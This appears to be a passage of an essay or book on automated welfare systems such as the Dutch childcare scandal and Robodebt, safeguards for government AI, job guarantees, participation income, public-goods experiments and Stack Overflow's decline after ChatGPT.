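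### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, people wrote the harshest rule, and software helped choose whom it was applied to. Parents receive an advance allowance for registered childcare, based on their own estimates, and must pay part of the cost themselves. For years, if a parent couldn't prove that she had paid her full share, the tax authority reclaimed the entire year's allowance. A mother who had received 10,000 euros and was missing proof of a 200-euro payment might have to repay all 10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019, when it ruled that repayments had to be proportionate.

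From 2013 the tax authority used a model to score claims for risk, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model learned from earlier cases and treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. The model gave no reason for a high score, so officials knew only that something was supposedly wrong with the claim. Parents knew even less, yet they had to prove that nothing was wrong. They often sent in thick bundles of documents without finding out which one was missing. If the authority decided that parents had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, it could also refuse them a normal repayment plan.

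Nobody has published a reliable error rate for the model. By 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, out of nearly 70,000 who had applied for compensation, but many of them had been penalised under the all-or-nothing rule or targeted in group fraud investigations that did not depend on the score. Families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes. More than a thousand of their children were placed in care at some point. The national statistics office later compared these families with similar ones and did not find that the scandal had raised the rate of such placements.

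A lawyer for some of the parents, a few journalists and two persistent members of parliament exposed the affair. A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 blamed the civil service, ministers, parliament itself and the courts, and the government resigned a month later. Switching off the risk model in 2013 would have spared some parents an investigation, but it would not have helped a mother with a missing receipt whom an official picked for another reason.

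### When benefits arrive without an application

Governments can also use the same kind of data to give people money. Many people who qualify for a benefit never claim it, because they don't know about it, can't face the forms or feel ashamed. Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan call these learning, compliance and psychological costs in *Administrative Burden* (2018), and argue that governments sometimes impose them on purpose to keep spending down.

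Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo (2019) measured part of this burden in an experiment with about 30,000 elderly people in Pennsylvania who probably qualified for help with buying food but weren't receiving it. Within nine months, 6% of those who weren't contacted had enrolled, compared with 11% of those sent a letter about the benefit and 18% of those sent a letter and offered help over the phone. More than four-fifths of those offered phone help still didn't enroll, though some may not have qualified for the benefit or may not have wanted it.

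Removing the application altogether does more to get people their benefits. Massachusetts used to automatically enrol people in free health insurance if they qualified but did not choose a plan. When the state began to require a choice, enrolment fell by about a third, according to Mark Shepard and Myles Wagner's "Do Ordeals Work for Selection Markets?" The people who dropped out were disproportionately young, healthy and poor. Since 2019, Estonia has offered parents family benefits once they register a birth, and they only have to confirm the offer.

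Automatic payment works only for people the state already has on file. In 2021 the American tax agency sent monthly child payments to about 35 million families without asking them to apply. It relied on tax returns, so families who earned too little to be required to file had to sign up, and many missed out.

A government could use its records to pay people automatically and still require an official to prove any debt with evidence of what the person earned. Estonia's and Australia's systems both combined data from different agencies. A parent in Estonia who does nothing misses a benefit she can still ask for later, whereas Australia's Robodebt could leave a person who did nothing with a debt. A mistake in an automatic payment can also become a debt, as the Dutch parents found when the tax authority checked the advances it had paid them.

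### What claimants learn about speaking up

A benefit that arrives automatically saves people time and embarrassment, but they rarely deal with the office that pays them. Whether this makes them more passive depends on what those dealings are like. The political scientist Joe Soss studied such dealings in "Lessons of Welfare" (1999) by interviewing Americans on two programmes. Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC) was then the main cash benefit for poor families, and most of the adults on it were single mothers. Social Security Disability Insurance pays people who contributed to it before they became unable to work.

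AFDC caseworkers could summon a mother to a meeting, demand documents about her private life and stop her payments. Mothers came to believe that the agency would do as it liked, and that complaining was useless or might provoke a caseworker to punish them. People on disability insurance received a fixed amount. They usually contacted the agency when they wanted something, and found that it generally responded. Both groups assumed that the rest of government worked like the agency they dealt with. In national survey data, AFDC recipients were less likely to vote than otherwise similar people, while those on disability insurance were not.

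The two groups differed in many ways before they claimed. Disability recipients had worked for years and had already got through a demanding application. Soss's third programme, Head Start, allows a closer comparison. It is a preschool programme for poor children that gives parents seats on the councils that help run it. AFDC mothers who had been involved in Head Start were more confident about speaking up, both at the preschool and in politics, than other AFDC mothers with the same caseworkers and similar incomes.

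However, more confident mothers may have been more likely to join Head Start's councils. Sarah Bruch, Myra Marx Ferree and Soss (2010) later followed families in 20 American cities and found that parents who went on strict cash welfare became less likely to take part in civic and political life, while those in Head Start became more likely to. Nobody assigned these parents to programmes at random, so the evidence is suggestive, but studies using two different methods found the same pattern.

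If Soss is right, a welfare system can make people passive by teaching them that objecting gets them nowhere, even if it doesn't pay them too much or make them too comfortable. Very few people objected in the automated cases. In the first Robodebt settlement, 680 of roughly 648,000 people filed objections, about one in a thousand, even though some 200,000 stood to receive nothing from it. It isn't clear why so few did. Some were probably satisfied, and others never read the letter or wanted to forget the whole thing.

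Soss studied caseworkers, and claimants may learn different things from software. Some people would rather answer questions on a computer than answer a stranger. But a mother who thought her caseworker was unfair could at least see who had decided against her, and could try a different caseworker or the caseworker's boss. Someone whose payment changes overnight with no explanation can't tell whether a person made the decision.

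### How far governments have moved to AI agents

The systems in Australia and Michigan followed fixed rules. Governments are now buying AI agents, which can carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The United Arab Emirates has announced some of the most ambitious plans. Abu Dhabi, its largest emirate, plans to automate all government processes under a digital strategy for 2025 to 2027, which has a total budget of 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion). Abu Dhabi's government app can already renew licences and pay bills on a resident's behalf. The federal government said in June 2025 that an AI system would advise the cabinet at its meetings from January 2026. Residents have little power over the government, so those who dislike the results will have to complain to the people who ordered the system.

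Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as a "minister" in September 2025 to rid public contracts of corruption. Diella had started that January as an assistant on the government's website, where it helped people obtain official documents. The title is partly symbolic, because the decree that created the post made Rama responsible for how Diella works, which at least makes it clear whom to blame.

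In the United States, the General Services Administration, which buys supplies and technology for federal agencies, has focused on tools for staff. In August 2025 it launched USAi, a platform where agencies can try chatbots from several companies for writing, coding and summarising documents. It also negotiated deals that gave agencies access to leading models for a dollar or less. An official who uses such a tool to summarise a claimant's file still makes the decision, but she may never see what the summary left out.

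These plans are far from a machine that decides who gets housing and food. But Robodebt harmed hundreds of thousands of people using little more than division, because the department treated the result as proof of a debt and collected the money unless someone objected. A government could give that authority to any software, simple or advanced.

### Notice, appeal, override and the power to stop

A notice protects people only if it reaches them and tells them enough to spot a mistake. The woman with 13 fortnights of work would have seen the error in Robodebt at once if her letter had said, "We have assumed that you earned 1,000 dollars in every fortnight of the year." The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments explain in plain language how they automate decisions and release their rules and algorithms for independent experts to check. That is easy for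 a rule that divides a year's income by 26, but a large AI model has no short list of rules to publish. A claimant would instead need to know which facts about her the model used and what would have changed the result.

Appeals corrected thousands of individual mistakes in Australia and Michigan but left the systems running. Australia has since replaced its tribunal. The new one must publish decisions that involve significant points of law and report recurring problems to ministers, and it can compel an agency to attend a hearing. A senior panel can issue rulings that later tribunal members have to consider. Kyrou, who went on to lead the new tribunal, is confident that together these changes would prevent another Robodebt. They probably would have exposed the scheme in 2017. But they work only after somebody appeals, and in Michigan hardly anybody did. The royal commission also recommended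 that the agency not collect a debt while the person disputes it, unless a law expressly allows it to. That would help people who need the money for rent.

Few claimants can afford a court case over a debt of a few thousand dollars. The Robodebt class action went ahead because a law firm agreed to charge nothing if the case failed, and the judge thought it would probably not have happened otherwise. People in a caretaker structure would need lawyers who did not depend on the provider and had a reason to take their cases.

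Many laws rely on a human official to catch the machine's mistakes. European data protection law, for example, restricts significant decisions that a computer makes alone. An agency can try to satisfy such a rule by having someone click "approve". In 2023 the EU's highest court made this harder by ruling that an automated credit score can itself count as the decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Human review can also fail. Dutch officials examined the parents' files, and Michigan's investigators saw thousands of cases that the agency later reversed. To catch more mistakes, officials would need the underlying records, enough time, and managers who don't punish them for disagreeing with the computer. An agency could check whether its officials exercise judgment by adding accusations it knows are false to their caseload and counting how many they reject.

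The power to stop a whole system is the rarest of these safeguards. The Australian department running Robodebt paused it in January 2017 and restarted it a few months later. In Michigan, a federal judge stopped the collections only after the agency had given up automatic decisions. A White House memorandum of April 2025 told US agencies to stop using AI in high-stakes decisions if it did not meet minimum standards, including human oversight and a way to appeal. But an agency can exempt its own systems, because its chief AI officer can waive those standards.

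An automatic limit would be harder to ignore. The law could suspend a system whenever independent reviewers overturned more than, say, a fifth of a random sample of its decisions. The sample would include people who never appealed. Tribunal decisions on averaging went against the department about 79% of the time, and Michigan's judges sided with the agency in only 8% of cases. Both schemes would very likely have failed such a test within months. Someone outside the agency, such as an auditor, a court or perhaps a citizens' assembly, would have to draw the sample.

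Stopping these schemes was easy in one respect, because they took money from people and claimants were better off as soon as the schemes ended. But if a court suspended software that paid everyone's income, people would have nothing to live on, so few judges would dare to do it. The right to stop such a system would be usable only if the law also required the government to keep paying everyone their last amount during the suspension, by a method that did not need the same software.

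## Guaranteed jobs and payment for taking part

Even if a government paid everyone correctly and on time, people without jobs could still have the long, empty days of Marienthal. Two proposals are meant to prevent this by paying people to do something. A job guarantee is a public promise of paid work to anyone eligible who wants it, so the state has to find or create the work. A participation income pays everyone who contributes in some recognised way, including through care, study and volunteering. It mostly pays people for things they already do.

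### How a job guarantee works

Schemes differ in who can join, what they pay, who chooses the tasks and how people leave.

| | Who could join | Pay | Who chose the work | How people left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India's rural scheme, from 2006 | Rural households, for up to 100 days a year | A daily wage fixed by the central government | Village councils, for at least half of the spending | When they liked, or when they had used up their days |
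| Gramatneusiedl, Austria, 2020–24 | Residents out of work for nine months or more | The agreed minimum for the occupation, about €1,500 a month | A social enterprise, with the town and the workers | For an ordinary job, or when the pilot ended |
| US Civilian Conservation Corps, 1933–42 | Mostly young, unmarried men from poor families | $30 a month, most of it sent home | Government agencies | After one or more six-month terms |

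The wage also affects people outside the scheme. A farmer or shopkeeper who pays staff less than the guaranteed job does, or treats them worse, may lose them to it. If the guaranteed job pays less than any private one, it will mostly attract people no one else will hire.

Managers also have to decide what to do about someone who never turns up. If they can dismiss him permanently, his job isn't guaranteed, but if they keep paying him, his colleagues will notice that he is paid without working. Most schemes offer guaranteed work as a step towards an ordinary job. In a caretaker structure there would be few ordinary jobs to move on to, so the guaranteed work would have to be worth doing for decades.

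### Deciding who takes part

The British economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a participation income in 1996 and returned to it in his book *Inequality* (2015). He wanted to pay people of working age who had a job or were looking for one, studied, cared for small children or frail relatives, or volunteered regularly for a recognised association. People too ill or disabled to do any of this would also qualify. He suggested a standard of about 35 hours a week, which people could reach by combining activities. A woman who looks after her father could then keep doing so, whereas a job guarantee might pay her to leave him for other work. Atkinson included the condition partly as a political compromise, because he thought voters would accept a broad payment more readily if recipients had to do something in return.

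Payroll records show who has a job and college records show who has enrolled, but nobody keeps a register of people who cook for a confused neighbour. Jurgen De Wispelaere and Lindsay Stirton argued in 2007 that officials would either have to check such claims properly, which would place a heavy burden on both them and the claimants, or let the condition become a formality.

Checks can do more harm than good when most people are honest. Suppose 10,000 people claim a participation payment for activities outside paid work, and 9,500 of them are telling the truth. If officials catch 80% of the false claims and wrongly reject 5% of the true ones, they will refuse 400 false claims and 475 true ones. Today most adults could prove their participation with a payslip. In a society with few jobs, most would depend on checks like these, which are harder to get right.

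Whoever writes the list of approved activities also gains power over the people who need the money. A government could recognise a choir but not a tenants' union campaigning against it. Even well-meaning officials would have to decide whether learning the guitar counts as study, much as Irish officials now decide who is an artist.

### Equal pay, with and without a job

Both proposals assume that taking part benefits people in ways that money alone doesn't. The best test of this comes from the camps in Bangladesh that house Rohingya refugees who fled mass killings in Myanmar. The refugees live largely on rations, have no legal right to a job and face military checkpoints if they leave. In these respects the camps resemble a caretaker structure, though the residents are very poor and many are grieving.

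Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, randomly assigned 745 adults who had not worked in the past two weeks to three groups, block by block. For eight weeks, one group received 50 taka a week (about $0.60) for answering a short survey. A second received 450 taka a week for the same survey. The third had a job that paid 150 taka a day for an average of three days a week, so their average weekly income matched the second group's. Four times each working day, they walked around their block and marked on a picture sheet what fifteen neighbours were doing, such as napping, praying or sitting at a tea stall. The work took about two and a half hours a day. The researchers told them that aid organisations would use the information to plan services.

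The researchers combined seven measures, including depression, stress, life satisfaction and self-worth, into one index. Compared with the first group, the workers scored 0.21 units higher, while the people who got the same money without a job scored only 0.06 higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Depression fell by 0.24 standard deviations among the workers, compared with 0.15 in a separate year-long counselling programme for Rohingya mothers. The workers also reported fewer days of illness and did better on memory and arithmetic tests, though the job required no reading or arithmetic.

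After the eight weeks, the researchers unexpectedly offered the workers one more week and asked what pay they would accept. About 70% were willing to work for nothing. The researchers then offered these people 200 taka, more than a day's wages, to answer a brief survey instead. Most turned it down, so 55% of all the workers chose unpaid work over the money. The average person in the camp had about 200 taka in savings. Almost everyone who agreed to the extra week worked it.

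Some workers may have hoped that loyalty would lead to another job. Hussam and colleagues tested this by giving half the participants a certificate of involvement, which made no difference to the workers' wellbeing. It is harder to dismiss the possibility that disappointment in the cash group explains some of the difference between work and cash. Participants heard about all three groups before watching a tablet assign them to one, so people in the cash group knew they had missed out on a job.

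The job seems to have helped by making people, mainly men, feel more valuable to their families. Men who received the cash without a job felt less valuable than before, while women felt more valuable with either the job or the cash alone. The researchers found little sign that the gains came from meeting people or helping the community. A calendar of working days made no difference either. These results don't fit well with Jahoda's latent benefits of work, although eight weeks of part-time work is a limited test of them. Men who see themselves as breadwinners may feel better when they earn, but that feeling could fade if their families would eat just as well without their wages, as they might in a richer, fully automated society.

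Ending the job did no measurable harm. Six weeks later, the former workers still reported less stress and more control over their lives than people who had received neither the job nor the larger payment. This is encouraging because residents in Schulz's retirement-home experiment declined when the visits stopped, but six weeks is a short follow-up.

### Back to Marienthal

From October 2020 to March 2024, the public employment service in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal, offered work to every resident who had been unemployed for nine months or more. Participants first had up to about eight weeks of training and counselling. Some then found ordinary jobs, and the service paid their full wages for three months and two-thirds for the next nine. The rest could work for a new social enterprise, which adjusted hours and tasks to their health and family duties. They renovated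 furniture, looked after public gardens, helped elderly residents and planned a cycle path. One man of 60, who had sent more than 600 job applications in three years, documented the history of Marienthal for the local museum.

Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, evaluated the pilot in three ways. They paired similar people among the first 62 participants and randomly chose one of each pair to start four months before the other. They also compared Gramatneusiedl with a weighted mix of similar towns, whose weights they had registered beforehand. Finally, they followed long-term unemployed people in three of those towns, because everyone in Gramatneusiedl eventually got the offer.

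In February 2021, only the first group had started their jobs. Their income averaged about €1,280 a month, compared with €890 for those still waiting. The first group also scored higher on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures what people get from work, including money, averaging 0.68 compared with 0.57. The clearest improvements were in money worries, feeling valued by friends and having enough to do. The workers also did better on collective purpose, time structure and social contact, but these differences were small enough to be due to chance. The job had no clear effect on depression, anxiety or physical health.

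Money worries make up one-sixth of that scale but account for about 31% of the gain. Without them, the gain falls from 0.11 to 0.09, so most of it comes from other parts of the scale. But more money may also make it easier to see friends and feel valued, and the trial can't isolate that effect because nobody received the extra €390 without a job. Kasy and Lehner think the extra income is unlikely to explain effects this large, citing studies in which cash did little for wellbeing. However, the German basic income pilot raised life satisfaction considerably, which is a reason for more caution.

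A year later, when both groups had been in the programme for at least ten months, participants still scored 0.13 higher on the same scale than people in the comparison towns. They also rated their own status higher. This comparison is less reliable than the randomised one, because only about a third of the people in the comparison towns answered the survey.

Employment records cover everybody and run to the end of the pilot. Over three and a half years, participants spent an average of 771 days in work, compared with 216 for similar people elsewhere. Subsidised jobs accounted for 556 of the participants' days. Time in unsubsidised employment rose only from 169 to 198 days, so the programme mainly supplied jobs, which was its stated aim, and did less to help people into ordinary ones. This fits earlier research, which according to Kasy and Lehner has generally found that public employment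 schemes do little for later job prospects.

Long-term unemployment nearly disappeared from the town, with no clear sign that other people lost their jobs as a result. Total unemployment fell by about one percentage point, but around three in ten of the comparison towns did at least as well, so the fall could be due to chance. The employment service spent an average of €1,092 a month per participant, compared with €850 per person in the other towns. Much of the money would otherwise have been spent on unemployment benefit.

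A programme for a hundred or so people can give each of them individual attention and take advantage of chance discoveries. A former canteen worker was doing a paid office internship at a funeral parlour when her employer noticed that she painted well. She now has a permanent job there, doing office work and decorating urns. Nobody knows whether an employment service could find suitable places for ten million people.

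### Programmes for millions

India's rural employment guarantee is the largest test of guaranteed jobs. Under a 2005 law, any rural household could demand up to 100 days of manual work a year. If the state didn't provide work within 15 days, it owed the applicants an unemployment allowance. Workers dug ponds, built village roads and levelled fields. In recent years, nearly 60 million households a year took part, for an average of about 50 days each. Wages often arrived late, and officials rarely paid the allowance.

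Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar (2023) studied a reform of the job guarantee scheme in Andhra Pradesh that made payments faster and harder to steal. Because the state introduced the reform in large areas chosen at random, they could measure its effect on everyone there, including people with private jobs. Earnings among households registered for the scheme rose by 14%, and 86% of the increase came from work outside the scheme. Private wages rose, and workers became less willing to accept low pay. Clément Imbert and John Papp (2015) also found that the scheme raised private wages, but they concluded that public jobs had replaced some private ones.

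A guaranteed job can therefore give people leverage even if they rarely use it, because their employer knows they have an alternative. They gain this leverage over landowners, but not over the government that funds the scheme. In March 2022 India's central government stopped paying for the scheme in West Bengal, citing corruption, and for more than three years millions of people went without work they had a legal right to. The state's high court ordered work to resume from August 2025.

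In December 2025 India's parliament replaced the 2005 law. The new law raises the limit to 125 days of work a year, but the central government now sets its spending for each state in advance, and the state must pay for anything beyond that. Most states must also cover 40% of the cost, whereas the central government used to pay the labourers' full wages. Critics such as the economist Jean Drèze, who helped to draft the original law, argue that work is no longer guaranteed if the budget is fixed. States can also suspend the work for up to 60 days a year around sowing and harvest so that farms have enough labour. An alternative job would give labourers the most bargaining power in those weeks, because that is when farmers most need them.

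The United States has longer records. During the Depression, the Civilian Conservation Corps put about three million young men to work planting trees, fighting fires and building parks. In a study that Chan and colleagues describe, Anna Aizer and co-authors found that taking part raised lifetime earnings by 4.6% and added about a year to the men's lives. It had no effect on their wages or employment in the short run, so anyone evaluating the program after only a year or two would have judged it a failure.

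The work itself may not have caused these benefits. The men lived in camps with regular meals and medical care, and they also grew taller, which probably had more to do with the food than with planting trees. Aizer and her co-authors mainly compared men who stayed longer with men who left sooner, and those who stayed may have been healthier or more determined to begin with. To check this, they examined a randomised trial from the 1990s of Job Corps, which houses disadvantaged young people and trains them for work, and found similar results. An earlier analysis of that trial by Peter Schochet and colleagues (2008), covering about 15,400 applicants, was less favourable, because earnings rose for a few years but tax records showed that only the oldest participants kept the gain. Job Corps also consists mostly of classes and training, so the trial provides little evidence about guaranteed work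 itself.

### Would people see through it?

The main objection to guaranteed jobs in an automated economy is that everyone would know the work was unnecessary. If a machine could build a cycle path in an afternoon, a worker who spent three months on it might feel that the state was humouring him.

In *Man's search for meaning*, Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec (2008) tested how people respond when their work is ignored or destroyed in front of them. They paid 104 MIT students to find pairs of letters on sheets of paper, with 55 cents for the first sheet and 5 cents less for each one after that. Students could stop whenever they liked. One group wrote their names on the sheets, and the experimenter looked at each sheet and filed it. For the second group, he put each sheet on a pile without looking at it, and for the third, he fed it straight into a shredder. The first group completed an average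 of 9.0 sheets, the second 6.8 and the third 6.3, so ignoring the students' work discouraged them almost as much as shredding it.

In a second experiment, 40 male students at Harvard were paid to build Lego figures, with less pay for each new one. Half saw their finished figures collect on the desk. The others saw the experimenter take each figure apart while they were building the next. The first group built an average of 10.6 figures and the second 7.2. Among students whose figures stayed on the desk, faster builders built more figures. Speed made little difference in the other group, apparently because students who were good at the task lost their reason to continue.

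These are small experiments on students who worked for perhaps an hour or two. Dana Chandler and Adam Kapelner (2013) tried something similar with about 2,500 online workers who labelled medical images. People who thought they were helping cancer researchers did more work than people who didn't know what the work was for. Those who knew that the researchers would throw the results away did as much as the people who didn't know the purpose, but less carefully. People in pointless jobs may therefore still turn up but put less effort into doing them well.

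None of this shows that people give up when a machine could do better. The Lego figures left on the desk were no more useful than the dismantled ones, and any factory could have assembled them faster, but it was enough for the students that nobody took their work apart in front of them. Similarly, a machine that grows more beans than Gramatneusiedl's public garden doesn't destroy the garden's beans, and residents can still pick them for free.

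The refugees' job was more structured than useful. It had a stated purpose, and somebody checked the sheets each week, which may have given them the recognition that Ariely and colleagues' first group of students got. But Hussam and colleagues point out that the refugees could have organised much the same activity themselves and never had. No group did the same job knowing that nobody would use the results, so we can't tell how much of the benefit depended on believing that somebody would. The refugees might also have stopped believing this after a few years if services hadn't improved.

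The Austrian jobs were more clearly useful, since people used the furniture and visited the museum. From separate interviews with participants, the sociologists Hannah Quinz and Jörg Flecker concluded that the programme's benefits depended on purposeful work that suited each person's health and circumstances. But these jobs existed in 2020, when the town had no machine that could do them.

India's 2005 job guarantee law gave people work that machines could do better. It told officials to use manual labour as far as practicable and banned machines that would replace workers, so villagers dug ponds by hand that an excavator could have dug in days. Millions came every year, but most needed the wages, so their attendance doesn't show that they found the work worthwhile. In a 2015 survey in Maharashtra, though, about nine in ten people who used the finished works called them at least somewhat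 useful. A farmer can value a pond, and perhaps take some pride in it, without caring how efficiently it was dug.

Some tasks avoid the problem because their value depends on a person doing them. An elderly woman who wants company may not prefer a robot to a neighbour, however well the robot does household tasks. Planners of a job guarantee would do well to start with such tasks, though a visitor who comes only for the pay could also disappoint her.

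### If the payment is the only income

People in both trials could refuse the job and still eat. The refugees kept their rations. In Gramatneusiedl, unemployed people had to attend an information event and the training, but the employment service suspended its usual penalties for turning down a job, so anyone who refused would have kept their benefits, which averaged about €890 a month. Nobody who received an offer after the training turned it down, although for various reasons 32 of the 112 eligible people did not end up in a job.

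If a guaranteed job were the only source of income, a person who refused it would have no income at all. The same job in the same garden would then be close to forced labour, and the studies of retirement suggest that people cope much worse with arrangements they did not choose. A supervisor could insist on longer hours or political loyalty, or order pointless work, which Ariely and colleagues describe as an effective way to show who is in charge.

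Workers would also find it hard to fight back, because a strike by people whose work nobody needs would do the state little harm and save it their wages. They would have less power than ordinary employees even if they worked just as hard. A participation income has a similar weakness, because people who objected to every approved activity would have nothing to live on.

One safeguard is to pay everyone a basic amount unconditionally and pay more to those who work. Workers could then leave a bad supervisor, which would give managers a reason to offer decent jobs. Workers would have more choice if councils, charities and cooperatives all offered jobs, and if people could propose their own, as they could in Gramatneusiedl. But if one government funded all of these employers, it could still cut pay at all of them at once.

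The basic amount would have to be high enough that people could realistically refuse a job, but then perhaps nobody would take one. In Gramatneusiedl, benefits came to nearly 60% of the minimum wage and people still took the jobs. However, those participants had grown up expecting to work, and many had spent years looking for a job. A 20-year-old whose parents had never worked might see no reason to accept the same offer.

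## What keeps people contributing to a common project

People do a lot of shared work without a wage or a government scheme. They edit encyclopedias, answer strangers' questions about code and repair the village canal. Much of what they produce is a public good, which everyone can use whether or not they helped make it. Each person can therefore leave the work to others and still enjoy the result, which economists call free riding.

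### The public-goods game

Economists study free riding with a simple game. Four people each start with 20 tokens, which they can exchange for money afterwards. Each person decides separately how many to put into a common project and keeps the rest. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, including any who contributed nothing.

If everyone gives everything, the project holds 80 tokens and each player gets 32. If one player keeps her tokens while the others give theirs, she gets 44 and they get 24. If nobody gives, everyone keeps 20. Each token given costs the giver 0.6, because she gives up 1 and gets 0.4 back, but it brings the group 1.6. Players who cared only about money would never give, and would each end up with 12 fewer tokens than if everyone had given everything.

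In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) had 112 students play this game for ten rounds, and for ten more in which they could also pay to punish each other. Each penalty point reduced the punished player's earnings from that round by a tenth. One point cost the punisher one token, and ten points cost 30. Some students kept the same partners throughout, while others got new ones every round.

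| Average number of tokens given, out of 20 | No punishment, all rounds | No punishment, last round | Punishment, all rounds | Punishment, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same partners | 7.5 | 3.2 | 17.0 | 18.2 |
| New partners each round | 3.7 | 1.9 | 11.5 | 12.3 |

In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, more than half of the students gave nothing in the last round when punishment wasn't possible, while 82.5% gave everything when it was possible and their partners stayed the same. In the groups with punishment and the same partners, a student who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average typically lost about two-thirds of that round's earnings. Students paid to punish even free riders they were unlikely to meet again, which Fehr and Gächter attributed to anger.

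Punishment also uses up money, so it can raise contributions and still leave people poorer. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) tested 360 versions of the game on 7,100 people. In the first set of experiments, punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had, but group earnings fell by 11% on the paper's scale. Punishment helped some groups a great deal and badly hurt others, and whether players could talk to each other best predicted the result.

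The results also vary by place. In "Antisocial Punishment Across Societies" (2008), Benedikt Herrmann and colleagues ran the game in 16 cities and found that in some of them, including Athens and Muscat, people often punished those who had given more than they themselves had. Punishment increased cooperation much less in those cities.

### Why giving fades

Giving usually fades without punishment, although most players aren't selfish. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, asked 140 students in Zurich how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the others. They classed 55% as conditional cooperators, who give more when others give more, and 23% as free riders, who give nothing whatever the others do. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, combined 17 repetitions of this kind of experiment with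 more than 7,000 people and found that conditional cooperation was the most common pattern and that hardly anyone gave generously regardless of what others did.

Conditional cooperators tend to give slightly less than they expect from others. If everyone gave 10 tokens in the first round and then 90% of the previous round's average, each would be giving about 4 by the tenth round. In Fischbacher and Gächter's simulations, giving declines this way even in a group with no free riders.

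This is a problem for any society in which contributing becomes rare, because people who would gladly do their share decide what to do based on what others do. Contributions can also recover. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, groups whose contributions had fallen close to zero recovered in the first round in which members could punish one another.

### Adding a machine

Suppose a machine also contributes to the project. If every token still paid everyone 0.4, the machine would make people richer without changing their choice. But most goods have diminishing returns, just as a town gains more from its first clinic than from its tenth. In this version, each of the first 80 units pays everyone 0.4, each of the next 80 pays 0.2, each of the 80 after that pays 0.1, and so on. The machine's output is counted first, and people can add their tokens to it.

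| Machine's output | What one person's 20 tokens bring the whole group | What each person gets if all four give | What each person gets if nobody gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 32 | 20 |
| 80 | 16 | 48 | 52 |
| 160 | 8 | 56 | 68 |
| 240 | 4 | 60 | 76 |

Once the machine supplies 80, a person who gives up 20 tokens brings the group only 16, so even someone who cared about the others as much as herself would keep the tokens. People can value the good as highly as ever and still stop contributing. It would be odd to blame them, because everyone is better off than before the machine arrived. But the payoffs don't include the practice, company and leverage that people lose when they stop.

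A weaker machine could make free riding worse. If it reduced the return on each token only to 0.3, the group would still receive 1.2 from every token, but the giver would lose 0.7 instead of 0.6.

Governments already supply goods that people might otherwise pay for or provide themselves. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* explains that donors who care only about the total funding would give a dollar less for every dollar the state spends. Donors who also enjoy giving, or want others to see them give, would cut back less. *Government support and charitable donations* (2017) combined earlier estimates and found that, in experiments, an extra dollar of government support reduced donations by 64 cents on average. In data from outside the laboratory, donations rose by 6 cents.

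The two results may differ because laboratory participants can see how much of their share someone else has paid, while most donors have little idea what a ministry spends. Some donors may even take a government grant as a sign that a charity is good. Volunteers' time is harder to study. One analysis of 24 rich countries from 1981 to 2000, described by IZA World of Labor, found that people were less likely to volunteer when social spending rose, but most comparisons between countries find little sign of this. No government has met every need, though, so donors and volunteers have always had gaps to fill.

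People don't seem to object much to contributing alongside a machine. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, put three people and a bot in each group and told some participants that the bot was an AI and others that it was human. Any effect of the label on giving was smaller than 5 tokens out of 100. The players saw only the group's total, and people may care more about who is human when they can see what each member gives. The review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) reports that people often cooperate less with a partner they know is artificial.

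Communication can make up for this. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) found that people in a two-player game cooperated with an AI 49% of the time without communication and 84% of the time when they could chat with it beforehand. With chat, they cooperated with the AI as much as with a human. But they tended to reciprocate with humans and often cooperated with the AI whatever it did.

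Machines can also help people cooperate without doing the work for them. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (2020), Shirado and Christakis added bots to networks of people playing a public-goods game. When the bots intervened in people's choice of partners, cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4%. In all these experiments, though, people's contributions still made a difference, and no machine could supply nearly everything by itself.

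### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer each other's questions for free. The answers stay online, so each one can help thousands of people. AI companies trained their models partly on this archive, and ChatGPT can now answer many of the same questions in private.

In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) measured ChatGPT's early effect on Stack Overflow. They compared weekly posts there with posts on two mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then of little use, and on similar programming sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had trouble accessing it. Six months after ChatGPT's release, posting on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to the other sites.

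The site was already shrinking, and some of its moderators had a reputation for treating newcomers harshly. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, object that a comparison with other websites counts anything else that happened to Stack Overflow as an effect of AI. Their criticism is reasonable for the first six months, but the later fall is so large that it is hard to explain without AI. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives these counts from the site's own database:

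| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the number of questions fell by about 8% a year. Had that rate continued, there would have been about a million in 2025, nearly ten times the actual number. The 1,442 questions in July 2026 were 0.7% of the number in March 2014, the busiest month.

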